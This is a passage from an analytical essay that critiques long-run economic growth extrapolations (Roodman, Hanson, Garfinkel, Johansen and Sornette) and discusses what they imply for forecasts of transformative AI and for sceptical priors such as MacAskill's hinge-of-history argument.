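The timing then has to come from a forecast of AI. In Davidson's example, someone who expects AI to start raising the growth rate in thirty years should assume that current growth continues until then and apply Davidson's projection only afterward. This moves the median from about 2080 to about 2110. If AI were to start raising growth in ten years, the same method would give a date in the early 2090s.

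Someone defending Roodman's median explosion date of 2047 could reject the demographic explanation and argue that the slowdown is only a pause. This would preserve his curve but leave the slowdown unexplained, with no way to tell when it will end. A century-long pause also wouldn't support his projection, in which growth recovers immediately. If the pause began in 1960, it would last until 2060, thirteen years after the median date.

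The curve's date of 2047 is a poor forecast under either reading of the slowdown. The explanation that best accounts for the slowdown gives no reason to expect that date, and the reading that keeps the curve can't explain why growth would speed up in time to meet it. The weak version of the argument is more plausible because it requires only that another acceleration be possible, and AI could cause one through the mechanism in the demographic explanation.

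The same theory also gives reason to doubt steady growth as the default expectation, because population growth is slowing. Davidson's tentative probabilities for the rest of the century reflect this. He gives about 30% to explosive growth, about 40% to average growth in output per person below 1.5% a year, and only about 25% to growth within its recent range of 1.5–5%. He says that on another day his figure for explosive growth might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%, and that it depends heavily on when he expects AI to be able to do people's work.

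## Smooth acceleration or a few separate jumps

Steady growth is puzzling only if we expect growth to keep accelerating. History may instead consist of a few long eras, each with its own typical growth rate, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as jumps from one era to the next. Steady growth within an era would then be normal, and Roodman's curve would be smoothing over a few separate jumps. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the evidence fits this view at least as well as it fits smooth acceleration.

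Garfinkel set out to test the claim that, from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1 in the growth equation). Kremer (1993) derived this claim from a theory of population and technology, and thought it broadly consistent with the population record until recent times. Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up a great deal around the industrial revolution, but he found almost no evidence that it had already been speeding up for thousands of years.

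### Population before 1700

Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 1700. This range leaves out the industrial revolution, which both sides accept and are trying to explain. The confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data are compatible with exponential growth (B = 0) but not with Kremer's value of 1. When he started with the oldest estimates and added later ones step by step, B did not become significantly greater than zero until about 1750.

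The result depends somewhat on the method. If longer intervals get more weight, B is significantly above zero for most of the period, mainly because of one observation, the very slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without it, B is again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the industrial revolution. Since that interval covers the start of farming, someone who believes in separate eras would expect growth to change then anyway.

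Garfinkel puts little weight on any of these regressions because he considers many of the figures close to "armchair guesses". As far as he can tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, a working paper on McEvedy and Jones's atlas, describes the atlas's figures before 1500 as "little more than guesses" for most countries.

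He also looked at regional studies that estimate past populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, such as bones and charcoal. Many show a sudden spurt of growth, often attributed to the start of intensive farming, followed by thousands of years of little growth, or even decline. That looks more like a jump than a smooth acceleration. But he worked from published graphs without doing his own statistical analysis, and thought there was about a one in three chance that such data can't help decide between the two views.

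### B above 0, and what counts as a good fit

Roodman replied in the discussion under Garfinkel's post that the important question is whether B is above 0, as in his own estimate of 0.55 for GWP. Rejecting B = 1 shows that Kremer's version is wrong but does not rule out an explosion. Garfinkel called this a "completely valid criticism" and admitted that his document had switched between the two definitions.

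The distinction also explains why the early data can reject a B of 1 much more easily than a B of 0.3. In Kremer's figures, population grew 72-fold between 5000 BCE and 1200 CE. If B were 1, the growth rate should also have risen 72-fold, which would be hard to miss even in poor data. If B were 0.3, it should have risen less than fourfold, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. Garfinkel's interval includes 0.3, and its upper end is only slightly below Roodman's estimate of 0.56 for population over the whole record. The early data provide no good evidence of a scale effect, but they are too weak to rule out one large enough to matter.

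Adding the modern data produces a clearly positive B, but Garfinkel points out that a single jump in the growth rate would do the same. Suppose an economy is observed ten times, each time at twice its previous size, and grows 0.05% a year at the five smaller sizes and 2% a year at the five larger ones. Growth doesn't depend on size within either era, but a straight line fitted to the logarithms of growth and size has a slope of about 0.8. Using that slope as B would predict infinite output in about 60 years, even though the economy might keep growing at 2% forever.

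Roodman replies that a proper test would catch this mistake. Any curve can "fit" the data if the analyst attributes every discrepancy to random error, so a model has to specify how the errors behave. Usually they should be independent of each other, but in the staircase example they would not be, because growth would start slightly above the fitted line, fall well below it, rise far above it at the jump and then fall below it again. Roodman notes that Kremer checked his errors for such patterns, whereas Garfinkel and most other writers on the subject never stated a model of the errors.

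This is a fair criticism of Garfinkel's comparisons, but it also applies to Roodman's model. Its errors come in runs, with growth above the model's predictions in the nineteenth century and below them in recent decades. A jump around the industrial revolution would produce this pattern, although the later fall in fertility could explain the recent shortfall.

Roodman accepts much of this. He built his model partly to find out whether the apparent revolutions could be noise around a smooth trend, and says that within the structure of his model "the answer was no". He finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and would put significant weight on the episodes being "entirely behind us". He still objects that nobody has a simple theory of such episodes, meaning equations that take the present state of the economy and produce jumps.

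### Growth before and after 1 CE

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the most detailed defence of continuous acceleration in the same discussion. One of his arguments is that population growth must have been much slower before 1 CE than after it. Suppose that population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years. With 170 million people in 1 CE, that would mean only 13,000 people in 10,000 BCE, when the usual estimate is four million.

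Christiano recognised that the argument depends heavily on the estimate for 1 CE. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold rise over the earlier period, not far from the 42-fold rise in the standard figures. He provisionally accepted that the data for these centuries are too noisy to show acceleration.

Kremer's figures, which Charles Jones also uses in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999), show another weakness. The growth rates below are calculated from these figures.

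| Period | Population (millions) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.004% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 to 50 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 to 170 | 0.12% |
| 1–600 CE | 170 to 200 | 0.03% |
| 600–1200 CE | 200 to 360 | 0.10% |

Growth averaged 0.04% a year before 1 CE and 0.06% a year from then until 1200. But if the comparison starts in 5000 BCE, once farming was under way, growth was slightly faster before 1 CE than after it, so the acceleration comes entirely from the slow first five thousand years. And if the population in 1 CE was 255 million instead of the estimated 170 million, an error that is quite possible, growth was slower after that date even with those years included.

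Christiano thought that losing this evidence should make everyone less certain, but he still favoured continuous acceleration because it is the simpler hypothesis. A model with three exponential eras needs three growth rates and two transition dates, while a smooth hyperbola needs only a pace and a scale effect. If each of these numbers could take ten plausible values, there would be 100,000 versions of the first model and 100 of the second. Even if someone started by giving the two models equal probability, each version of the first would typically get a much smaller share. The best version of the first model would therefore have to fit the data much better than the best hyperbola to end up more probable.

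Garfinkel replied that he was not committed to three neat exponentials. He thought growth in each era was more likely irregular, with a rough upper limit. That may well be closer to the truth, but it predicts very little, so it is hard to test against the curve. Christiano thought such additions brought the view closer to his own, that growth sometimes accelerates and might do so again.

Christiano's best evidence comes from after 1500, when the data are better. Growth rose in several steps between 1500 and the post-war boom, rather than switching from one steady rate to another. Garfinkel answered that a transition between eras could easily take a few centuries and need not look tidy, especially since potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population an unusual boost at the start of this one.

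But if the transition lasted from 1500 to 1950, world output grew nineteenfold during it, which is more than four of the about fifteen and a half doublings since 10,000 BCE. A "jump" that covers over a quarter of those doublings is hard to distinguish from continuous acceleration.

### Reasons to expect different eras

Garfinkel leans towards separate eras mainly because of economic historians' accounts of how people produced things. Nomadic foragers could not accumulate much equipment, and human evolution may have driven a good part of their growth. Farming societies grew by clearing land, breeding better crops and animals, and trading more widely. He attributes much of China's growth between about 200 and 1800 CE to new varieties of rice, American crops and land reclamation, and a minor part to better machines.

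Energy limited all these societies. Nearly all of it came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. A water wheel could supply more, but only to machinery beside it. Coal and later electricity removed this limit, and organised research became a major source of growth for the first time. An equation in which 10,000 BCE and 1950 differ only in the size of the economy leaves out these changes.

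The location of the industrial revolution is also hard to explain with a theory based on population. Britain produced far more than its share of the important inventions, while China, with about 30 times as many people, made little technological progress in the same period. Modern growth rates vary for reasons unrelated to population size. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, and the most obvious difference between them is their institutions.

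Roodman responds that economists' concept of technology already includes institutions and culture, because it covers everything that affects how much a society produces from given inputs. More people can form more societies, which try out different arrangements and copy the successful ones. Christiano adds that listing differences between eras doesn't support a jump unless there is some reason for them all to arise at once. If they arise at different times, the acceleration should be fairly smooth.

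Garfinkel offers the economic historian Robert Allen's account as an example of how the changes could be connected. In Allen's account, expanding trade raised English wages, and high wages made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines, which could run on cheap coal. Fossil fuels mattered little before the nineteenth century, so on this view they can't explain why growth had already picked up after 1500. Christiano replied that he would most like to be able to forecast this earlier acceleration.

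They also disagreed about what would have happened without Britain. Garfinkel cites estimates that China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and that average incomes fell by about a quarter, and says there is almost a consensus that China was not close to an industrial revolution. Christiano finds this compatible with his view because a few centuries are well within the noise of a model covering twelve thousand years. He thinks China would have had a good chance of innovating and growing rapidly again within another 500 years. Nobody can check this, and a theory that allows delays of 500 years is of little use for choosing between forecasts of 2047 and 2100.

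### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson modeled growth as a series of separate eras well before this debate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted a series of exponentials to 54 estimates of world output going back to 2 million BCE. He calls each exponential a growth mode. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy but grows much faster than the old one, so it hardly affects total output for a long time and then dominates it.

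In the version he prefers, old output x and new output y combine as

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where a determines how abrupt the transition is. When a is 1, the two simply add up. A higher value means that the new mode replaces the old one and the change is sharp. With a lower value they help each other, and the change is gradual. Hanson's estimate is 2.4 for the transition from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land, and 0.094 for the transition to industry.

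| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | unknown | 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | about 140 times | over 9.2 by 2000 |

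The projection assumes the next speed-up will be about as large as one of these. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is 329 weeks, and dividing that by each of the three speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The final version of the paper, which Karnofsky quotes in *A note on historical economic growth*, gives it as "roughly two weeks or less". An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67 million-fold in a year.

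This is far more extreme than Roodman's projection for any date except the last moments before the explosion. Roodman also points out that Hanson's reasoning, applied repeatedly, leads to a singularity. A mode of eight two-week doublings would last 16 weeks. The next mode, 150 times as fast, would last about 18 hours, and all later modes combined would take only minutes. Hanson doubts that the series could continue like this and expects growth to hit physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

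Hanson's model fits much better than the simple hyperbola he compares it with, which reaches infinity in 2004. Its average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the hyperbola. But it has eight adjustable parameters, while the hyperbola has three. The remaining errors also aren't random, since Hanson describes the main ones as fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Without a model of those errors, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the extra parameters.

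The preferred version also fits recent growth poorly. Its parameters imply that world output would grow by about 5.5% a year in 2020, when the industrial mode overtakes the farming one, and faster after that. Actual growth was 2.9% in 2019. Replacing the smooth curve with eras explains steady growth only if the current era has already settled at its typical growth rate, which it hasn't in this version.

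### Two weeks from three comparisons

The two-week estimate is precise because the very few cases behind it happen to agree. Hanson, in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, notes that there have been at most five growth modes so far. Only three of those in the table measure economic output, so there are two economic transitions. The third speed-up compares the evolution of animal brains with the growth of human populations, which are different quantities. Hanson includes it because he considers brain growth the relevant process before humans, but he warns that brain growth doesn't translate directly into output.

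Even the count of two economic transitions is uncertain. Hanson's other version, which adds the exponentials together, needs four modes to fit well. It splits the industrial revolution into a mode that doubles every 58 years from 1730 and another that doubles every 15 years from 1903. Its average error is 1.8%, almost the same as before, with the same number of parameters. But the last two speed-ups are only about fifteenfold and fourfold in this version, so the next doubling time could be anywhere from 0.05 years (under three weeks) to four years. A four-year doubling time would mean growth of 19% a year, which is below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

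Hanson's dates vary just as widely. He estimates them by assuming that industry will last for as many doublings as one of the earlier modes. Across the two versions and two ways of counting doublings, he gets ten dates between 1963 and 2162. Three of them had already passed when he revised the paper. World output has doubled once since 2000, so by his preferred count industry has now lasted for more doublings than either hunting or farming did.

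Hanson tested the method on old data, using only figures up to 1900. The four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the following century, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred version predicted 22-fold growth, mostly because it put the transition to industry around 2060. Hanson concludes that his timing estimates are less reliable than his growth rates. The successful prediction also concerns an acceleration that had already started by 1900, which is easier to extrapolate than one that hasn't begun.

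A harder test would be to predict the industrial revolution from the earlier growth modes alone. On Hanson's figures, hunting lasted 8.9 doublings, and farming began to dominate in 4856 BCE with a doubling time of 909 years. Someone who assumed that farming would also last 8.9 doublings would have expected the next mode around the year 3200. That is more than a thousand years too late, even though 8.9 is fairly close to the 7.6 doublings that farming lasted.

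Hanson's forecasts have kept the same general form, but the numbers have changed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message from June 1998, Hanson (1998) suggested a new growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he forecasts a new mode within a century or so, with a doubling time of a month or less. He also concedes there that the data on the forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor".

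### Other attempts to find the eras

Researchers who have looked for the breaks in other data disagree about where they are and whether there are any. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) concludes that population growth was "remarkably stable" and hyperbolic throughout, with no sudden takeoff at the industrial revolution. But its analysis also includes a break, a shift from a faster hyperbola to a slower one between 500 BCE and 500 CE, a period for which the population figures are mostly guesswork.

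One archaeological finding is hard to explain with Hanson's model. Archaeology's *Analysis Suggests Farming Not Responsible for Population Boom* reports that radiocarbon dates from hunter-gatherer sites in Wyoming and Colorado imply long-term population growth of 0.041% a year, about the same as among European farmers of the period. At that rate, the population would double in roughly 1,700 years, more than a hundred times as fast as in Hanson's hunting mode. The researchers suggest that climate or biology may have limited growth regardless of how people got their food. The finding covers only one region, and foragers can't have grown at that rate for two million years, but it is a reason to doubt that farming by itself caused the jump. It doesn't support the smooth curve either, since the researchers found one steady rate for most of the past 12,000 years.

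A newer argument is that growth in modern economies isn't exponential even within an era. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) studied total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. They find strong evidence that it rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. If productivity rises from 100 to 101 in a year, growth is 1%, but once it reaches 200, the same increase is only 0.5%.

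On this view, growth slows down unless something makes the yearly increases larger. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, discusses an earlier version of the work, in which the increases became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Philippon suggested treating these breaks as random, with a 0.5–1% chance each year, which would give a roughly 30–50% chance of at least one more by 2100. But a break only makes the annual increases larger, and none of the past ones produced growth anywhere near 30% a year. The blog's author finds random breaks unsatisfying because growth has sped up so much over the long run that breaks ought to be getting larger or more frequent.

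AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) lists the analyses by Roodman, Garfinkel and Hanson but does not take a side. Its own "very crude" check, which plots doubling time against GWP, puts the industrial revolution almost exactly on trend. This plot, like Roodman's chart, can easily make a large departure look small.

### What the dispute changes

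Karnofsky thinks the historical record fits accelerating growth reasonably well, though ambiguously. In *A note on historical economic growth* he asks what would happen to his case if better data ruled out that pattern. He would have to give up Roodman's extrapolation, but he thinks a good replacement would still show a good chance of explosive growth this century, and he offers Hanson's as a reasonable best guess. He also argues that growth theory would still predict an explosion if machines could do all the work. Overall, he thinks his conclusions would look "about right", but the arguments for them would be "some amount weaker".

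He is right about the theory, because models of full automation don't depend on how many people lived in 1 CE. But they would lose some historical support if the industrial revolution came from English wages and coal. If a feedback loop between population and ideas drove the acceleration, that loop has already transformed the economy once, and AI would be restoring it. Without that precedent, the past contains no example of the loop producing explosive growth, and the case that AI will produce it has to rest on the models.

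The extrapolation from jumps is much weaker than he suggests. Karnofsky himself says there are no very strong reasons to expect growth modes to follow a particular pattern. Without such a pattern, two or three jumps that nobody can fully explain give no basis for choosing this century over a later one. Hanson's ten dates span two hundred years because equally reasonable assumptions about the same few cases produce different dates. So the jumps can't support a forecast of 2047 if the smooth curve turns out to be wrong.

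Garfinkel's alternative allows for another acceleration. He thinks someone convinced of separate eras should put the probability that growth, having jumped twice, will jump at least once more above 50%. That prediction has no deadline, so it could be true even if growth did not jump again for a thousand years. But it is enough for the weak version of the growth argument, and Christiano takes little more than this from history.

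Hanson and Christiano both suggest that a new growth mode should exist as a small, fast-growing part of the economy before it affects the total, and that looking for such a part is more useful for judging timing than the date of the last jump. Hanson's example is the number of scientific journals, which has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. At that date, world output took around a century to double. Christiano imagines an automated sector that doubles every one or two years. If it started at 0.1% of the economy and doubled every year, it would at first add only a tenth of a percentage point to growth, too little to notice in GWP figures, but it would reach a tenth of the economy's original size in less than seven years.

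## What a projection of infinite output can mean

The smooth curve projects infinite output, a problem that doesn't arise if history is seen as a few separate jumps. Output can't be infinite, so the curve must fail at some point. But premise 2 is only that the old pattern, projected forward, gives far faster growth this century. Whether that holds depends on where the curve fails.

### Does infinity refute the model?

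Davidson argues that a growth model can be informative within the limited range of conditions where it applies, even if it gives nonsense outside that range. He therefore rejects the simplest response to a projection of infinite output, which is to throw the model out as false because it implies an impossibility. Explosive growth also doesn't require infinite output. Trammell and Korinek distinguish Type I growth explosions, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date, from Type II explosions, in which output reaches infinity. Lee's double exponential is an example of Type I.

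Premise 2 requires much less than infinite output. In Roodman's fitted equation, growth reaches 30% a year when GWP is about $990 trillion, or 13 times its 2019 level. That is fewer than four more doublings, after about fifteen and a half since 10,000 BCE, so the equation could be wrong about the hundredth doubling without affecting the premise. The equation already gives more than twice the actual growth rate, which is a much better reason to distrust it than its projection of infinite output.

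Roodman also considers a milder reason to reject the projection, which is that the best model of the past may not be the best model of the future. Perhaps technology can only progress so far. Aeronautics, for example, changed much less in the half century after the first Moon landing than in the half century before it. But he thinks declaring a complete break with the past adds an assumption that may be unnecessary. He prefers to suppose the accelerating pattern still matters and ask what would stop it.

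### A change of regime

In physics, an infinity often means that a theory has left out something that becomes important near the limit. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, applied this idea to history. They fitted accelerating curves to two thousand years of population and GWP estimates and to several stock-market indices, and estimated that the singularity would come in 2052, give or take ten years. They wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", and didn't expect anything to become infinite.

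One of their examples is a coin spinning on a table, which whirls faster and faster as it settles. In the idealised equations, it makes infinitely many rotations in a finite time. Air resistance and friction bring a real coin to an abrupt stop. Johansen and Sornette thought something similar had already begun to round off the population curve. Population growth peaked around 1970, about 80 years before their projected date. Those 80 years are only 4% of the period they studied, so they still considered the transition abrupt.

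This makes their idea hard to test, because faster population growth would have fitted an approaching singularity, and they counted slower growth as the start of the transition. The date is also less certain than it looks. A simple fit to the population data gave 2078. A more elaborate curve, with waves that get shorter as the date approaches, gave 2056 in its best solution and 2079 in another. The ten-year margin comes from refitting the elaborate curve with a few observations added or removed. It leaves out the one version that clearly disagreed, which used only data up to 1970.

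Population also gives a reason to doubt premise 2. Its trend pointed to infinity until people began having fewer children, and the regime changed without an explosion first. If output does the same, Johansen and Sornette will have been right about a transition, but output will never grow by 30% in a year.

### What Roodman's equation leaves out

Roodman says his model neglects three things that would matter more as growth became extreme: innovation happens in finite steps, people change what they invest, and energy and resources are limited.

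Calculus treats innovation as a stream of infinitely small improvements that spread around the world instantly, but real inventions take time to adopt. Roodman thinks the approximation may be good enough when growth is 1% a year, but perhaps not when it is 1% an hour. On the smooth curve, growth reaches 1% an hour only about a week before the explosion, so delays of an hour or so hardly affect the forecast.

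Longer delays matter much sooner. Suppose that growth throughout each decade depended on output at the start of that decade, beginning with the equation's 7.1% in 2019. Growth would be 7% a year in the first decade, 11% in the second, 19% in the third and 53% in the fourth. Output would never become infinite, but growth would still pass 30% in 2049, about a decade later than with no delay. This fits Roodman's conclusion that time lags prevent output from becoming infinite but still allow it to become "stupendously big".

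The model also largely fixes how people divide their output. In Roodman's simulated economy with several inputs, people invest 25% of output in capital, 20% in creating and sustaining the population, 4% in education and 2.5% in research. He based these rates roughly on recent world spending, and they stay the same from the Stone Age to the explosion, apart from small adjustments as technology improves. Fixed rates do little harm in a model that settles into steady growth, but they are much less believable when incomes double every few years. People might spend more of their new wealth or work less, which would slow growth, or they might invest far more because the returns were so high. It isn't clear which effect would be larger. The fall in fertility was a change in how people used their output, and it slowed growth.

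Roodman argues, following the economists Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly, that the flow of usable energy from the sun and the Earth's interior effectively caps output. Standard growth models leave out this limit because they assume that production doesn't use up its inputs. Any cap rules out infinite output, but it would rule out 30% growth only if it were below about 13 times the output of 2019, and Roodman doesn't estimate how high it is.

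### A simulation that ends in collapse

Roodman added depletion to his simulated economy to see what it would do. In the original version, the stock of natural resources never changes. That holds growth back a little, but the economy still explodes around 1800. In the new version, resources recover slowly by themselves and production uses them up:

yearly change in resources = 0.001 × resources − 0.01 × output

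By resources he means what nature provides before anyone works on it, such as oil deposits or uncleared grassland. The stock starts at 1, and all other starting values are the same as in the run that exploded.

Resources grow as long as output is less than a tenth of the resource stock. At the start, output is only about 0.4% of the stock, so resources build up and the take-off comes about a thousand years earlier. Output then quickly rises above a tenth of the stock and uses up resources faster than they recover. The stock collapses, and output quickly falls to zero.

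In the equations, this happens with very little warning. Output depends on resources raised to the power 0.1, so if nothing else changes, losing half the stock lowers output by only 7%, and output halves only once the stock has shrunk by 99.9%. Technology and capital are growing explosively in the meantime, so output can keep rising until the resources are almost gone.

The two numbers in the equation are illustrative, and the collapse depends on the strong assumption that a unit of output always uses up the same amount of resources, however scarce they become. Nobody in the simulation conserves anything or switches to cleaner energy. Roodman hopes this makes the scenario unrealistic, and it is not a forecast of environmental collapse.

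This model produces a long period of slow growth followed by a take-off, much like the historical pattern, but its output never becomes infinite. The infinities in simpler models are therefore a poor reason to dismiss accelerating growth altogether. In the simulation, however, an economy heading for collapse can look very much like one heading for enormous wealth until shortly before the end.

### Does instability favour collapse as much as explosion?

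Roodman ultimately reads the projection only as a sign of instability, meaning that GWP "might someday spike or plunge". This reading is easier to defend than a predicted date, but one can object that instability is an equally good argument for collapse.

In the fitted equation, collapse has practically no chance, because GWP would first have to fall about a million-fold. Roodman got a collapse only by adding a variable for resources and choosing its numbers himself. The historical record also shows far more growth than decline. In his series, GWP rises 46,000-fold, and the largest fall from one observation to the next, between 1300 and 1400, is only 4%.

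That isn't very reassuring, though, because observations a century apart can hide much deeper temporary falls. Several of the dangers Roodman mentions, including nuclear winter, engineered pandemics and AI itself, are also recent or still to come. Ten thousand years without them can't show how likely they are to end growth. So the objection is wrong about the fitted equation but largely right about the future, because the main causes of a modern collapse are missing from the data, as is AI.

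### AI is not in the data

Roodman's GWP series contains no measure of AI, and his model with several inputs doesn't single it out either. As that model approaches an explosion, technology, capital, population and skills all go to infinity at the same time, which doesn't indicate what would trigger the explosion.

Johansen and Sornette had a similar kind of curve in 2001, with a similar date, but did not include AI among the futures they discussed. They suggested a severe recession caused by environmental damage, a transition to a society that values knowledge and art above material wealth, or the colonisation of other planets, which might start a new acceleration that ends in another singularity centuries later. Roodman, writing in 2020 for a funder with an interest in AI, calls AI "the most plausible channel" for another explosion.

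Roodman's reasons for choosing AI come from technology rather than the growth record. People have built machines that can travel over land, fly, see, calculate and communicate, all of which took evolution millions of years. He wrote that no machine could yet match people at making and carrying out plans in complex environments, and that a machine that could do so would open up major new ways of producing things. He also suggested that AI systems might one day do the economic accounts and count the welfare of artificial minds as part of GWP. Some of the explosion would then come from a change in what GWP measures.

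If growth reaches 30% a year and stays there, AI is probably the cause, which is premise 4. The argument is weak at an earlier step, because the growth record can't show that the economy will reach that rate instead of stagnating or collapsing. Expecting AI-driven growth over those outcomes requires a further premise, that people can build AI able to replace human workers in most of the economy, including research, and will do so this century before something else stops growth.

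The evidence for that premise has to come from the study of AI. Davidson, for example, cites a survey in which AI practitioners put the chance that AI would make full automation possible by 2080 at about 30% or 60%, depending on the framing of the question. Anyone who accepts the higher figure already has a strong reason to expect transformative AI this century, and the growth curve adds little to it. A reader could also accept the whole growth record and still expect stagnation, if they thought such AI was impossible.

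AI could transform the economy without causing a growth explosion. Trammell and Korinek found that standard growth models allow AI to have almost any effect on growth, including making it negative, raising it permanently by a modest amount, or causing an explosion of either type. An AI disaster that wrecked the world economy would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, but the AI that caused it wouldn't count as transformative on Cotra's definition, which requires faster growth.

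### Why 2047 is not a date for AI

If AI does cause the next acceleration, it would have to arrive before the explosion date. On a smooth curve that ends in 2047, growth passes 30% a year around 2041, and AI would have to come before the growth it causes. The curve doesn't show how long before. Davidson cites work by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggesting that the economic effects of a technology can lag decades behind its cutting edge. A five-year lag would put the arrival of the right kind of AI around 2036, and a twenty-year lag would put it around 2021.

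Subtracting a lag also wrongly assumes that the curve describes growth driven by AI. Growth on the curve is already about 6.5% a year in 2019, when AI was a very small part of the economy, and it rises smoothly past 10% around 2029, with no point at which a new cause takes over.

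## Modern growth as an answer to sceptical priors about AI

People often object, before they look at any evidence about AI, that transformative AI this century would be extraordinary and so requires extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky uses economic history mainly to answer this objection. The growth record may help here even if we can't use it to predict when transformative AI will arrive.

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering the detailed evidence, and a sceptical prior is a low one, based on how extraordinary the claim is. One reason for a sceptical prior is that the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for generations, while AI that automated science could raise growth to 100% a year or more. If that were coming, a sceptic might expect growth in the richest countries to be speeding up already. In 2021, Karnofsky found this reasoning reasonable and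 said it made him especially doubtful of forecasts that put transformative AI in 2036 or earlier.

The other reason is that there are many centuries, and only one can be the most important. Karnofsky compares this to a founder saying their start-up will be the next Google. There may be millions of start-ups, and hardly any become Google, so the founder has to explain what makes theirs different.

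### MacAskill's prior

*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) gives a careful version of the argument from counting. The title comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then, rather than investing them for later. He asks whether people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, if civilisation eventually spreads to the stars.

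To set a prior, he treats each person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. The chance of being among the million most influential is then a million divided by the total number of people. If there are a trillion trillion people to come, the chance is one in a million trillion. With only 100 trillion, it is still one in 100 million.

Only strong evidence can overcome a low prior. The Bayes factor measures that strength as how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill estimates that a clinical trial that just passes the usual test of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as decisive. He doubts that informal arguments about future technology can provide much stronger evidence.

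He also finds the claim "fishy", which is different from unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, but people who see one still believe what they saw. If the cards come out in perfect order, though, the best explanation is that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, when people conclude that they live at the most influential time ever, they are more likely to have made a mistake than to be right. One of his examples is Li Si, who told the ruler of Qin more than two thousand years ago that "this is the one moment in ten thousand ages".

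MacAskill's 2019 forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* makes an earlier version of the argument, which counts centuries instead of people and starts from a prior of one in 100,000. It assumes that about one in a hundred ordinary centuries would also have looked like the hinge of history to the people living in it. The Reformation and the world wars are possible examples. The fact that our century looks like the hinge therefore has a Bayes factor of at most 100, which raises the probability to at most one in 1,000.

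These numbers are priors for this being the most influential century, not for transformative AI. AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did and a later century could still be more influential, for instance if people then knew far more about how to do good, as MacAskill expects. A more relevant starting point is how often such changes have happened. Farming and industry are the two usual examples in the past 12,000 years, a rate of about 1.7% per century. Two cases are very few, but this rate is more than a hundred thousand times higher than one in 100 million.

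MacAskill's own later work treats rapid change as a serious possibility. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses a century of progress happening in a decade and the dangers that could come with it.

Even in 2020, MacAskill thought fast growth was the best argument against his position. If the future depends on a few critical inventions, people are more likely to reach one when technology is advancing quickly. He reasons that growth can't stay this fast for more than about 10,000 years. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the most influential time being one of unusually fast growth should therefore give at least 10% to its falling within that period. Spread evenly over a hundred centuries, that is 0.1% each, which is far above his prior but doesn't favour the present century over the next few dozen.

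### Why growth of 2% a year can't last

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky begins his reply with two charts of the same data. The first starts in 1950 and shows a steady line that seems bound to continue. The second starts in 5000 BCE, and the period since 1950 appears as a tiny, nearly vertical segment at the end. Growth of a few per cent a year has lasted for only about two hundred of the thousands of years of civilisation. Science may show a similar pattern. In Isaac Asimov's chronology of discoveries, which begins in 4 million BCE, 553 of the 654 pages cover the time since 1500, though Karnofsky concedes that such books probably favour recent events.

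He then asks how long such growth could continue. He projects growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate in the richest countries, forward by 8,200 years. The economy would then be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size, since the base-10 logarithm of 1.02 is 0.0086, and multiplying that by 8,200 gives 70.5.

To count the atoms in the galaxy, he takes a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass, 4.5 trillion suns, and assumes all of it is hydrogen, the lightest element. This gives 5.4 × 10^69 atoms, which he rounds up to 10^70. Astronomers think most of the mass is dark matter, which isn't made of atoms, so the true number is lower. Even with 10^70 atoms, each one would have to support about three economies the size of today's. People couldn't get more atoms from other galaxies in time, because even light would cross only a small part of the Milky Way in 8,200 years.

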